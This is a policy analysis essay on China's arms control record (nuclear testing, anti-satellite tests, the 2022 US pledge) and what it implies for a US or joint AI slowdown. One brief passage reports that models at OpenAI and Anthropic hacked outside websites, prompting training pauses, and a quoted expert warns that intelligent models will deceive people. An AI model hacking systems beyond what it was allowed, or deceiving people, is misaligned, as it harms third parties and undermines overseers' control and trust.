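On September 30, the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled, or muffled, nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Scientists can use the results to refine their models of such explosions. The United States ran similar experiments between 2021 and 2023, and Rodgers and Bermudez think these may explain why DiNanno's statement was more definite than earlier compliance reports. If so, publishing the relevant results would let seismologists elsewhere check the American analysis of the June 2020 signal.

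A source told CNN in October that the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear sites came from China, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Guancha, a Chinese news site, reports that they also covered test sites and were still informal, and that Reuters could not verify CNN's account. Sputnik reports that, according to an American official, Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September.

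On October 9, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the reports did not match the facts, according to Phoenix Television. She did not specify what was wrong, so she may have been denying that there were any discussions or disputing only some details. In early November, Vesti, a Russian state outlet, still described the visits only as a possibility. The risk-reduction talks planned after the Shenzhen summit could give the two governments another chance to discuss the visits.

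If China did propose the visits, it has become more open than when it declined to go to Nevada. But it has not agreed to open the sites that matter most. In March 2026 it showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing. A laboratory tour could build trust but would reveal little about whether China tested in June 2020. Even at Lop Nur, visitors could not rule out an old underground test by looking around. They would need to know where to drill for radioactive debris, and the seismic data do not give a precise location.

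### What guilt or innocence would mean

Proof of a deliberate test would do the most damage to the reciprocity view, because the test ban has equal terms and China presents its moratorium as evidence of restraint. Supporters of that view could argue that one test does not outweigh decades of compliance, particularly if it was an accident or an experiment close to the legal line. A series of muffled tests with yields in the hundreds of tons would be much harder to excuse.

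If China has tested in secret, that would be the clearest example supporting the exploitation view of China cheating where others were unlikely to catch it. China would have collected new test data while American scientists relied on old data, simulations and subcritical experiments. Supporters of this view would still need to show that American restraint contributed to China's decision, because China might have tested even if the United States had been testing too.

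Supporters of the modernization-first view could attribute a secret test to new military needs, such as small warheads for a regional war. But they would then have to give up their prediction that China usually keeps its agreements because it signs only after meeting its main needs. The test would suggest that China signed a permanent ban when it had met those needs only temporarily.

If China has not tested in secret, the reciprocity view would gain the most support, because China would have kept to a limit for 30 years despite having much to learn from testing and a fair chance of hiding small explosions. The exploitation view predicts cheating under these conditions, so its supporters would have to explain why China complied. The modernization-first view would remain plausible if existing warhead designs and computer simulations were enough for the current build-up, as Hui Zhang's research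 suggests they may be.

The public evidence is too weak to show whether the June 2020 event was a small explosion or an earthquake. Until Washington releases more of its intelligence or China allows better monitoring, the accusation should change people's views of China's record only a little. Closer seismic stations could reveal whether China tests in the future, but not what happened in 2020.

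## Anti-satellite tests and the American pledge of 2022

China promised to stop nuclear testing, and the United States accuses it of secretly breaking that promise. By contrast, China refuses to rule out *destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests*, in which a country fires a missile from Earth to destroy a satellite, but it has not held one since 2007. No country can hide such a test, because others track the debris. China's conduct is therefore much clearer here than in nuclear testing, although its motives are no clearer.

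### The weather satellite

On January 11, 2007, China used a missile to destroy FengYun-1C, one of its own aging weather satellites, at an altitude of 865 kilometers. The collision left 3,533 pieces of debris large enough to track, according to *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025), a survey by the Secure World Foundation, an American group that studies space security. Eighteen years later, 2,535 of the pieces were still in orbit.

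Beijing did not confirm the test until January 23. China Daily then reported that the foreign ministry considered the "experiment" to be "no threat" (cited in Raju and Su, *Seeking Stability in Outer Space*, 2026). China may not have intended a threat, but the debris threatened every country with satellites at similar altitudes.

The United States had last destroyed a satellite in September 1985, with a missile fired from a fighter jet, and Congress then blocked further tests against satellites. China does not seem to have rushed to exploit this pause, although its own test came 21 years into it. China had started its first anti-satellite program in 1970 and closed it in 1980, before the pause began. Its next known project to build an interceptor dates from 1995, ten years into the pause.

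The United States also kept its ability to destroy satellites during the pause. In February 2008, thirteen months after China's test, it shot down one of its own failed reconnaissance satellites with an SM-3, a missile defense interceptor. Washington said the satellite's toxic fuel could endanger people if it fell to Earth. India and Russia later conducted their own tests. The debris figures for these three countries come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* and Panda and Silverstein's *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* (2022).

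| Date | Country | Trackable debris | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China | 3,533 pieces | 2,535 still in orbit in early 2025 |
| February 2008 | United States | About 175 pieces | Soon fell, because the satellite was very low |
| March 2019 | India | Hundreds of pieces | One left in orbit by April 2022 |
| November 2021 | Russia | More than 1,500 pieces | Endangered the crews of two space stations, one of them Chinese |

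China's 2007 test was much worse than the others because of its altitude. At 865 kilometers the air is so thin that debris can take decades to come down. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) gives a total of 6,904 pieces of debris from all of the four countries' anti-satellite tests, with 2,773 still in orbit. China's test produced about half of the total, but roughly nine-tenths of what remains.

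### Hitting a missile instead of a satellite

After 2007 China kept testing interceptors, but it fired them at ballistic missiles or without a target. These tests can still show whether an anti-satellite weapon works, because intercepting a missile is so similar to intercepting a satellite. In both cases, a rocket carries a *kill vehicle*, a small guided craft, into space and releases it. The kill vehicle finds the target with its sensors, steers into its path and destroys it by hitting it.

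The difference is where the fragments go. A satellite at 865 kilometers travels at about 7.4 kilometers per second, fast enough to stay in orbit, and many of its fragments stay there too. A ballistic missile and a kill vehicle both move too slowly to orbit, so their fragments fall back to Earth.

A satellite is usually easier to hit than a missile because it follows a predictable path and releases no decoys, and the attacker can choose when to fire. A country that can intercept missiles in space can therefore be fairly confident of hitting a satellite, provided its interceptor can fly high enough. As a rule of thumb, a missile can lift its payload to a height of about half its maximum range. The SC-19, the interceptor that destroyed FengYun-1C, seems to be based on a missile with a range of up to 2,500 kilometers. It could therefore reach about 1,250 kilometers, high enough to hit most satellites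 in low orbits.

The dates below come from the 2025 survey and from the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), a fact sheet.

| Date | Target | Result or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Ballistic missile | Hit at an altitude of 250 kilometers |
| January 2013 | Ballistic missile | Hit |
| May 2013 | None known | Rocket reached about 30,000 kilometers |
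| July 2014 | Probably a ballistic missile | China called it a missile defense test; the United States called it an anti-satellite test |
| October 2015 | None known | Probably a test of the rocket |
| July 2017 | Probably a ballistic missile | Malfunctioned |
| February 2018, February 2021, June 2022, April 2023 | Probably a ballistic missile | China announced each as a missile defense test |

The June 2026 update of *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) still described China's tests after 2007 as non-destructive.

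Some of these launches may have had nothing to do with satellites, since China has its own reasons to want missile defenses. The Secure World Foundation found no public evidence that the 2015, 2017 and 2018 launches were anti-satellite tests. The July 2014 launch is the only one since 2007 that the US government has publicly and officially called an anti-satellite test.

China's account of the May 2013 launch is harder to believe. The Chinese Academy of Sciences said it was a scientific flight that climbed more than 10,000 kilometers and released barium powder. The US military said the rocket had nearly reached geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, where the United States keeps its early-warning satellites. One analyst calculated that the rocket must have reached at least 30,000 kilometers to come down where it did in the Indian Ocean. The Secure World Foundation knows of no research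 published from the flight and concludes that China was most likely testing the rocket for a new anti-satellite weapon.

The same ambiguity protects American programs. The United States has no acknowledged anti-satellite missile in service, but it has working missile defense interceptors that can be used against satellites, as the Secure World Foundation (2025) notes. Either government would find it hard to ban the other's anti-satellite missiles without also limiting missile defense.

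### The pledge and the vote

On April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". It was the first country to make this promise. The United States adopted the moratorium without waiting for its rivals, as it had when it halted nuclear testing thirty years earlier.

The United States gave up very little with its 2022 pledge. Panda and Silverstein point out that the pledge largely put into words what had been American practice since 2008. It allows the United States to build anti-satellite missiles and test them against an imaginary target in space. Panda and Silverstein still welcomed the pledge as a first step toward an international rule.

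Harris criticized the Chinese and Russian tests but did not mention India's, and the American commitment did not mention the United States' own shootdown of a satellite in 2008. The Federation of American Scientists argues that naming only some of the countries responsible deepens divisions at the United Nations. It wants future proposals to acknowledge every country that has carried out such a test.

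On December 7, 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), urging all countries to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. China voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India and Pakistan abstained. By February 2026, 37 countries had made the pledge themselves.

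China often presents itself as a partner of the developing world, but most developing countries voted for the resolution, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and South Africa. Similar pressure had helped bring China into the nuclear test ban in 1996. One difference is that China was then the only country still testing. In 2022 Russia also opposed the resolution, and China had not destroyed a satellite for 15 years, so it had no recent test of its own to defend.

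### What China objected to

In May 2022 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, complained that the American pledge did "not mention development, production, deployment, or use of such weapons". He was objecting that the United States had given up only one way of testing anti-satellite weapons and could still keep them.

The United States gave up little when it pledged in 2022 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. The Federation of American Scientists argues that Washington would almost certainly not have given up these tests unless it was already confident that it could disrupt its rivals' satellites. But China had not conducted such a test since 2007, so it too would have given up little by making the pledge. China probably refused for some reason other than an urgent need to test.

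Beijing prefers a treaty that it drafted with Russia. The two countries presented it in Geneva in February 2008, a year after China's test, and revised it in 2014. Members would promise not to place weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against other countries' satellites, terms that have almost no overlap with the American pledge.

| Activity | American pledge | Chinese–Russian draft treaty |
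|---|---|---|
| Destroying one's own satellite in a missile test | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Building and deploying anti-satellite missiles on the ground | Allowed | Allowed |
| Placing weapons in orbit | Allowed | Banned |
| Attacking another country's satellite | Not covered | Banned |
| Legal force | None | Binding on members |

Li's objection therefore also applies to China's proposal. The draft treaty would let China develop, produce and deploy the kind of missile that destroyed FengYun-1C, and even test it on another Chinese satellite. Panda and Silverstein note that Beijing and Moscow do not acknowledge these missiles as space weapons.

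Each side has proposed banning what it can most easily do without. The United States offered to give up a kind of test it had not needed since 2008. The draft treaty would prohibit the interceptors that Washington now wants to put in orbit for its Golden Dome missile defense system, while China has not openly placed any weapons there. China has long feared American missile defenses, so it has more at stake in such a ban than diplomatic advantage.

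Raju and Su think it is unclear whether China opposes every ban on destructive tests. China might accept one that also covered the development and use of anti-satellite missiles, one that covered weapons fired from other satellites, or one that was legally binding.

### Refusing a promise and breaking one

If China destroyed another satellite, it would defy a large majority of the world's governments. Unlike a secret nuclear test, though, destroying a satellite would not break a promise, because the General Assembly's resolution is not binding and China voted against it.

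An open refusal is less harmful than a broken promise to a country that has to plan around China's behavior. The United States knows that it cannot count on China to refrain from these tests, so it can prepare for one. A false promise might have led it to prepare less. The refusal is also evidence against the idea that China signs whatever will improve its image and then cheats, since this agreement would have been popular and required it to give up little.

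But because China has refused to make even a weak promise, other countries cannot accuse it of bad faith if it tests, and it has not had to explain under what conditions it would test. The American moratorium is only a little firmer, though a president who ended it would have to openly reverse a public commitment.

### What China has done since the pledge

Since the American pledge, China has destroyed no satellites and has not tested interceptors more often than before. The Secure World Foundation lists 11 known or suspected Chinese tests from July 2005 to the pledge, including two before the destruction of FengYun-1C. That is about two every three years. It lists two more in the nearly three years between the pledge and early 2025. The pledge did not forbid tests that destroy no satellites, so China did not take advantage of anything the United States had given up.

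China has meanwhile improved other ways of interfering with satellites, which neither the pledge nor the resolution covers. The Center for Global Security Research (2025), part of an American weapons laboratory, sees China focusing more on weapons that disable satellites without breaking them apart, partly to lower the risk of escalation.

Some of this work involves satellites that can approach others. In January 2022, three months before the pledge, the Chinese satellite SJ-21 docked with a dead navigation satellite and towed it to a higher orbit. This technique is useful for clearing debris, but it could also remove a working satellite. In 2024, five Chinese satellites maneuvered around each other less than a kilometer apart. American officials called this "dogfighting", a word that Raju and Su reject because all five satellites were Chinese and nothing about the exercise resembled combat.

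In the second half of 2025, SJ-21 repeatedly docked with another satellite, SJ-25, probably to take on fuel. If so, it was the first refueling in geostationary orbit, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026). China has not explained what the satellites were doing. The United States does similar things. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) records close approaches by American surveillance satellites to three Chinese ones over the past year.

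China is also working on jammers and lasers. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, reports that Chinese military exercises regularly include jamming of communications, radar and navigation satellites. It also says that China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors, and that more powerful ones could damage the satellites themselves by the late 2020s. In May 2023 an American satellite company photographed what appeared to be large lasers under an open roof at a site in western China. As of early 2025, the Secure World Foundation had found no public evidence that China had used jammers against satellites in a military operation.

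China voted against a limit on anti-satellite tests, but its work on the capabilities that the limit left out is much older than the American pledge. China began researching lasers for use against satellites in the 1960s, reportedly blinded a satellite with one in a 2005 test, and was practicing close approaches in orbit by 2010. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Warned of Risks from China's Growing Space Capabilities* (2025) reports that a US commission sees in these programs a strategy of blinding American forces at the start of a war. The pledge did not cause this work, and there is no sign that it sped it up.

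### Why China refuses to promise but does not test

The dates give little support to the idea that China is quietly answering American restraint while refusing to endorse a rule that Washington wrote. China last destroyed a satellite in 2007, 15 years before the pledge, and the United States destroyed one in 2008. China could still be matching the unannounced American pause since then. But it did not respond with a test of its own when India, a rival, destroyed a satellite in 2019, or when Russia did in 2021.

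A simpler explanation is that debris now threatens China's own satellites. China had 1,506 payloads in orbit by mid-2026, according to the U.S. Space Force, including more than 510 that can gather intelligence. It is building two huge communications networks in low orbits and keeps a crew on its space station. It recently had to launch an emergency spacecraft to the station because debris had damaged another spacecraft's window. The Secure World Foundation thinks the widespread condemnation of the 2007 test has also shaped how China tests.

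But fear of debris doesn't explain everything. China could have tested against a satellite in a much lower orbit, as India did, and most of the debris would have come down within a few years. A country worried about debris should also want its neighbors to stop making it, which is a reason to vote for the resolution. To explain the vote, we need another motive, such as solidarity with Russia or a wish to hold out for limits on American missile defense.

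Or China may have stopped because its weapon was finished. The US Space Force considers the system China tested in 2007 operational, and American intelligence had reached the same conclusion by 2019. Tests against ballistic missiles can keep crews trained and the technology up to date. This would resemble China's decision to stop nuclear tests in 1996, when it had completed most of its new warheads.

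The weapon for higher orbits doesn't fit this explanation as well. China is known to have launched it only once, in May 2013, and the Secure World Foundation thinks it would need several tests to be useful. If China kept testing weapons because their engineering was unfinished, it should have tested this one more by now. China may have lost interest, or it may have decided against using such a weapon because the debris would endanger its own satellites in geostationary orbit almost indefinitely.

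China already had a finished weapon and feared debris, which explains its conduct better than quiet reciprocity does. Both reasons are China's own, as we would expect under the modernization-first view. The exploitation view fits poorly, since China did not increase the kind of testing that the United States gave up. The reciprocity view does not easily explain China's vote against the resolution, which asked the same of every country. Supporters of that view can reply that equal terms are unfair when one side is also building missile defenses in orbit.

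Future events could help to separate the explanations.

| Event | If China is quietly reciprocating | If China fears debris | If China's weapon is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States destroys a satellite again | China feels free to do the same | China still holds back, or tests at a very low altitude | China has no need to respond |
| China develops an interceptor it is unsure of | It tests without destroying a satellite while the United States holds back | It tests against missiles or a very low satellite | It may destroy a satellite again |

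The second event may already be under way. The Federation of American Scientists cites a Chinese military magazine's claim that a new mobile system, the HQ-29, can hit targets at 2,000 kilometers, and the Secure World Foundation has examined reports of a new Chinese anti-satellite interceptor. If China deploys such a weapon without destroying a satellite to test it, it will be harder to argue that China has avoided such tests only because it had nothing left to test.

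Other governments could also test China's stated objections by offering it a legally binding version of the same narrow ban, and then a wider one that covered building and deploying the missiles. If China accepted either, its complaint about the American pledge was probably sincere. If it refused both while the United States continued with Golden Dome, they still wouldn't know whether China wanted to keep its missiles regardless or only as long as Washington was building missile defenses.

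## What the record predicts for an AI slowdown

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argued that Washington should ask Beijing before assuming the answer. China's arms control record gives some evidence on whether it would pause, but much depends on the kind of slowdown, because China has responded differently to a rival's unilateral restraint than to treaties with equal terms.

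### What people are proposing

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

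Dario Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. They would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In November he outlined a law that would include speed limits on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In early December, though, he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China (reported in Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

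Most campaigners for a pause want China to take part. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks opponents who keep attacking a unilateral American pause that almost nobody has proposed. PauseAI, which the dialogue calls the biggest activist group in the field, asks for an international pause under a treaty that includes China.

A unilateral pause could happen without much planning. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training new models this summer after some of their models hacked outside websites. They largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. After a worse accident, the US government might order a longer halt before reaching any agreement with Beijing.

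### How each side uses the record

Opponents of an AI agreement cite arms control history more than supporters do. Dodge and Hochberg use it to predict that China would cheat. McGuire expects Beijing to resist any limit on its AI because it would see the limit as arms control. He also argues that China's leaders lack the experience of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which changed American and Soviet minds. Nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing of substance before the crisis, he writes, but within nine months of it the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban.

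China has accepted some limits without a crisis of that kind, including the comprehensive test ban and chemical inspections. But McGuire thinks governments need a shock, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes a similar point in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, citing the global standards that followed the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown. This summer's AI incidents have not had that effect so far. Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China, but the two governments have not agreed on any limit.

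The R Street Institute cites the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, and argues that an AI program that broke a treaty would look the same as one that obeyed it.

Some people in Beijing draw their own lesson from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

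Supporters of an agreement rely more on statements by Chinese experts and on what the Communist Party has reason to fear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns about superhuman AI, collects such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In it, the computer scientist Andrew Yao warns that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tells the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for American Progress adds that a runaway American model could cause chaos in China and threaten the Party's rule. These are reasons China might want a limit, but they don't show that it would comply with one.

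As evidence of that, *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, cites the country's civilian nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese regulators. The chemical weapons ban is a stronger precedent because its inspections are mandatory, whereas China opened its reactors voluntarily.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. Opponents of a slowdown ask whether China would stop because the United States had stopped, and China's nuclear testing in the 1990s helps their case. Supporters ask whether China would keep an agreement that bound both countries equally and included inspections. Its conduct under the chemical weapons ban is evidence that it would.

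### The episodes side by side

The columns of the table follow the five questions from the opening section.

| Episode | Rival gave up | China meanwhile | China accepted | Cost to China | Visible breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exports, from 1968 | Helping others get the bomb | Helped Pakistan | Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, more promises in 1996 and 1997 | Sales to Pakistan and Iran | Sometimes |
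| Biological weapons, from 1969 | The whole American program | Kept an offensive program, by the American account | A ban without inspections, in 1984 | Unknown | Rarely |
| INF Treaty, 1987 to 2019 | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Built a large force of them | Nothing | Nothing | No limit to breach |
| Missile exports, from 1987 | Sales of larger missiles | Sold missiles, later mostly parts | Promises from 1992, export controls in 2002 | Sales and influence | Yes for missiles, less so for parts |
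| Warhead cuts of 1991 | Thousands of warheads | Kept its arsenal about the same size | Nothing | Nothing | No limit to breach |
| Test moratorium, from 1992 | Nuclear tests | Tested seven more times | Its own moratorium and the test ban, in 1996 | New test data | Yes for large tests, not for small ones |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Large stockpiles | Had a small program, which it says had ended | A ban with inspections, in 1997 | Little military power, but access to its factories | Often |
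| New START, 2011 to 2026 | Deployed warheads above 1,550 | Grew slowly, then quickly from about 2020 | Nothing | Nothing | No limit to breach |
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Destructive missile tests | Destroyed no satellites, improved other weapons | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

China has never quickly matched an American halt. It took nearly four years to stop nuclear testing and fifteen to join the biological weapons ban, and it still refuses the anti-satellite pledge. The shortest of these delays was more than five times the eight-month lead McGuire thinks the United States has in AI. If China took four years to join an AI pause, it would join far too late to protect that lead.

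The table also shows no clear case of China speeding up because a rival had stopped. China tested more often in the 1990s and expanded its arsenal quickly after 2020, but both seem to have had mostly other causes.

### How closely AI resembles nuclear testing

Whether the test moratorium of 1992 is a good parallel for an American AI pause depends on five features.

The United States was ahead then and is ahead now, which makes the two cases more alike. McGuire's eight-month estimate dates from shortly before the May summit. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI on its own, still put Chinese models only months behind.

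The American lead in computing power is much larger. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much computing power as American firms this year. An estimate in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's total capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies also use American chips, either smuggled in or reached through data centers abroad. This may be why *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the overall American advantage at only about tenfold. It estimates that safety laws would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. A pause could reduce the advantage far more.

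In 1992, however, the United States could safely let China catch up a little, because American warheads would deter an attack whatever China learned from a few more nuclear tests. A country that falls behind in AI has no comparable protection.

Unlike nuclear tests, AI models earn money. In that respect AI is much less like the test moratorium than like the missile trade, in which Chinese companies kept selling parts after Beijing had made promises. The Economist reports that Chinese experts tend to see AI as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". In 1996 China held up the test ban talks seeking an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which had never been shown to be profitable, so it would probably fight harder for exceptions that let its companies keep improving commercial AI. American companies would want exceptions too, and Washington would find an AI pause harder to sustain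 than a halt to nuclear testing.

A breach of an AI slowdown would also be harder to detect than a breach of the nuclear testing moratorium. Foreign seismologists could detect all seven of China's tests from 1993 to 1996 without its permission, but no instrument can detect from abroad what a data center is training. The Economist describes two possible remedies, inspections of data centers and automatic reports on their activity to an international umpire. Leicht and Singer think an agreement on pacing would need some way to check compliance, but they call the science of verification "nascent". Inspectors would at least have few countries to cover, since the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the world's most advanced computing power. Outsiders can also test any model that a Chinese company releases, but not the ones it keeps private. For now, checking an AI pause would be more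 like looking for very small nuclear tests than like counting the large ones of the 1990s.

In nuclear testing, the unilateral pause let China gain ground, and the treaty then froze most of the American advantage. An AI slowdown should work in much the same way, but the comparison is complicated by *distillation*, the practice of training a model on another model's output. Chinese companies train some of their models this way on American ones. *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow everyone. Companies that rely on distillation would have trouble overtaking a paused United States, but they could still catch up by copying the American models already published.

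The biggest difference between the nuclear test moratorium and an AI pause is speed. When the American moratorium began in 1992, the United States had held 1,054 tests and China 38, a ratio of about 28 to 1. China held seven more tests over nearly four years, and the ratio was still 23 to 1. In AI, eight months of ordinary progress could bring China to where the United States had stopped. But an AI pause is also faster to end. The American companies that stopped training this summer had largely restarted by September, whereas in 1993 Clinton could only order preparations for a test in 1994.

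### Four ways to slow down

The three views of China's conduct lead to different predictions about four possible designs for an AI slowdown. Each cell of the table gives a prediction and the past episode that best supports it.

| Design | Exploitation view | Reciprocity view | Modernization-first view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended American pause | China speeds up to take the lead (more frequent tests, 1992 to 1996) | China doesn't speed up, and may slow down if it shares the fear behind the pause (steady arsenal after 1991) | China continues at its own pace (work on other space weapons after the 2022 pledge) |
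| American pause with a deadline and a threat to resume | China sprints until the deadline (tests after Clinton's warning in 1993) | China stops if the deadline comes with an equal treaty (signing the test ban in 1996) | China hurries to finish what it needs, then considers a limit (its last tests, in 1995 and 1996) |
| Verified joint pause | China signs and cheats where inspectors can't see (the alleged test of 2020, which is unproven) | China joins and mostly complies (the chemical weapons ban) | China delays until it is closer to the United States (refusal to join nuclear talks) |
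| Joint pause that keeps chip export controls | China signs, then gets chips secretly (missile parts sold despite promises) | China refuses, because only one side goes without chips (rejecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968) | China refuses, because it would fall further behind afterwards (rejecting the 1963 test ban) |

Some invented numbers show how much these predictions matter. Assume that the United States is eight months ahead, both countries normally advance at the same speed, and Chinese companies can advance without new American models to copy.

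Suppose first that the United States pauses for a year. If China continues at its usual speed, it draws level after eight months and ends the year four months ahead. If it works 50% faster, it draws level in a little over five months and ends the year ten months ahead. If it also stops after six months, the United States keeps a two-month lead. In the first case, a pause meant to give safety researchers more time gives them only eight months, however long the American companies wait, because after that a Chinese company would be building the more dangerous models.

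Such a pause might also collapse if China refused to join. The Carnegie Endowment argues that China helped to undo the INF Treaty just by staying out, because Russia resented limits that did not apply to its neighbor. American AI companies would have the same complaint if they lost customers to Chinese companies that had not paused.

A six-month deadline would reduce the risk to the United States. Its lead would shrink to two months if China continued at its current pace, and China would end up one month ahead if it worked 50% faster. The threat to resume would be more believable than Clinton's was, since AI companies would profit from restarting. But China gains nothing by stopping if the United States plans to resume regardless, so Washington would have to promise a longer pause if China joined. In the 1990s the approaching treaty seems to have influenced China more than the American threat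 did, so a deadline without negotiations would probably achieve little.

A verified joint pause keeps the lead at eight months if both sides comply. If China secretly continued at a quarter of its usual speed for a year, the lead would fall to five months. The larger problem is persuading China to join. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, believe that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual agreement. China did accept a large permanent disadvantage when it signed the test ban, but it already had a nuclear force it considered adequate. It might accept a temporary AI pause more easily. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require the two governments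 to trust each other.

Amodei's plan is closest to the last design, though it would slow AI without stopping it. He wants to coordinate with China while continuing to deny it advanced chips. China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei was asking for cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

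The reciprocity and modernization-first views both predicted this refusal. But Beijing was reacting to a company executive's essay and might answer a formal American offer differently. The terms may also matter. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who according to MIRI argued in 2025 for cooperation with the United States on existential risks, responded to Amodei's plan by pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

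Shortly before AI talks planned for September, China's state broadcaster published two principles that many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. The first was that the two sides should separate genuine security threats from ordinary competition, and the second was that the United States should show that any rules also bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks American companies already largely meet the second. Either government could use these terms to test the other's sincerity, Beijing by proposing an agreement based on them and Washington by accepting them.

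Dropping the chip controls would remove China's best argument for refusing a slowdown, but it would also make a secret breach easier, because China would have more chips to hide. Washington could instead offer to relax some controls after inspectors confirm that China is complying. The missile trade is a discouraging precedent, since Washington twice lifted sanctions in return for promises that Chinese companies then stretched or broke. The exchange over nuclear trade and Iran went better, because China gave up large reactor sales, which would have been easy to detect.

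### How far a few cases should move anyone

Nine episodes may look like enough evidence to settle the matter. They aren't, and a short calculation shows why. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China generally exploits its rivals' restraint, and a 50 percent chance that it would speed up during an American AI pause. The reader then studies five episodes in which China did not clearly speed up because a rival had stopped. If each such result is twice as likely when China doesn't exploit restraint as when it does, and the five cases are independent, the odds that China exploits restraint fall from even to 1:32, a probability of about 3 percent.

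But the same small group of leaders and the same ideas about deterrence lay behind several of the cases, so later cases partly repeat the evidence from earlier ones. If the five together count as only two independent cases, the odds fall to 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 percent.

The reader also has to ask whether China would treat AI the way it treated weapons. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that it would, and that otherwise the history is no guide at all. The chance that China would speed up during an AI pause is then:

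(1/3 × 20 percent) + (2/3 × 50 percent) = 40 percent.

Other readers would begin with different beliefs.

| Starting belief that China would speed up | After five independent, fully relevant cases | After five related cases with a one-in-three chance of being relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | about 1 percent | 15 percent |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 40 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent | 70 percent |

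Under the more realistic assumptions, the record narrows the gap between a trusting reader and a suspicious one from 60 points to 55. Someone who thinks AI is more like weapons should change their estimate more. A middle reader who sees a two-in-three chance that the history is relevant would go from 50 percent to 30.

A single direct test could matter more than all five historical cases. Suppose American companies paused for two months and Chinese companies did not speed up, and that this result was four times as likely if China would not exploit a longer pause than if it would. The middle reader's estimate of the chance that China would exploit a longer pause would fall from 40 percent to about 14. The effect would be smaller if Beijing recognized the pause as a test, because a government that planned to exploit a long pause would have good reason to show restraint during a short one.

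### The objection that nuclear history is the wrong guide

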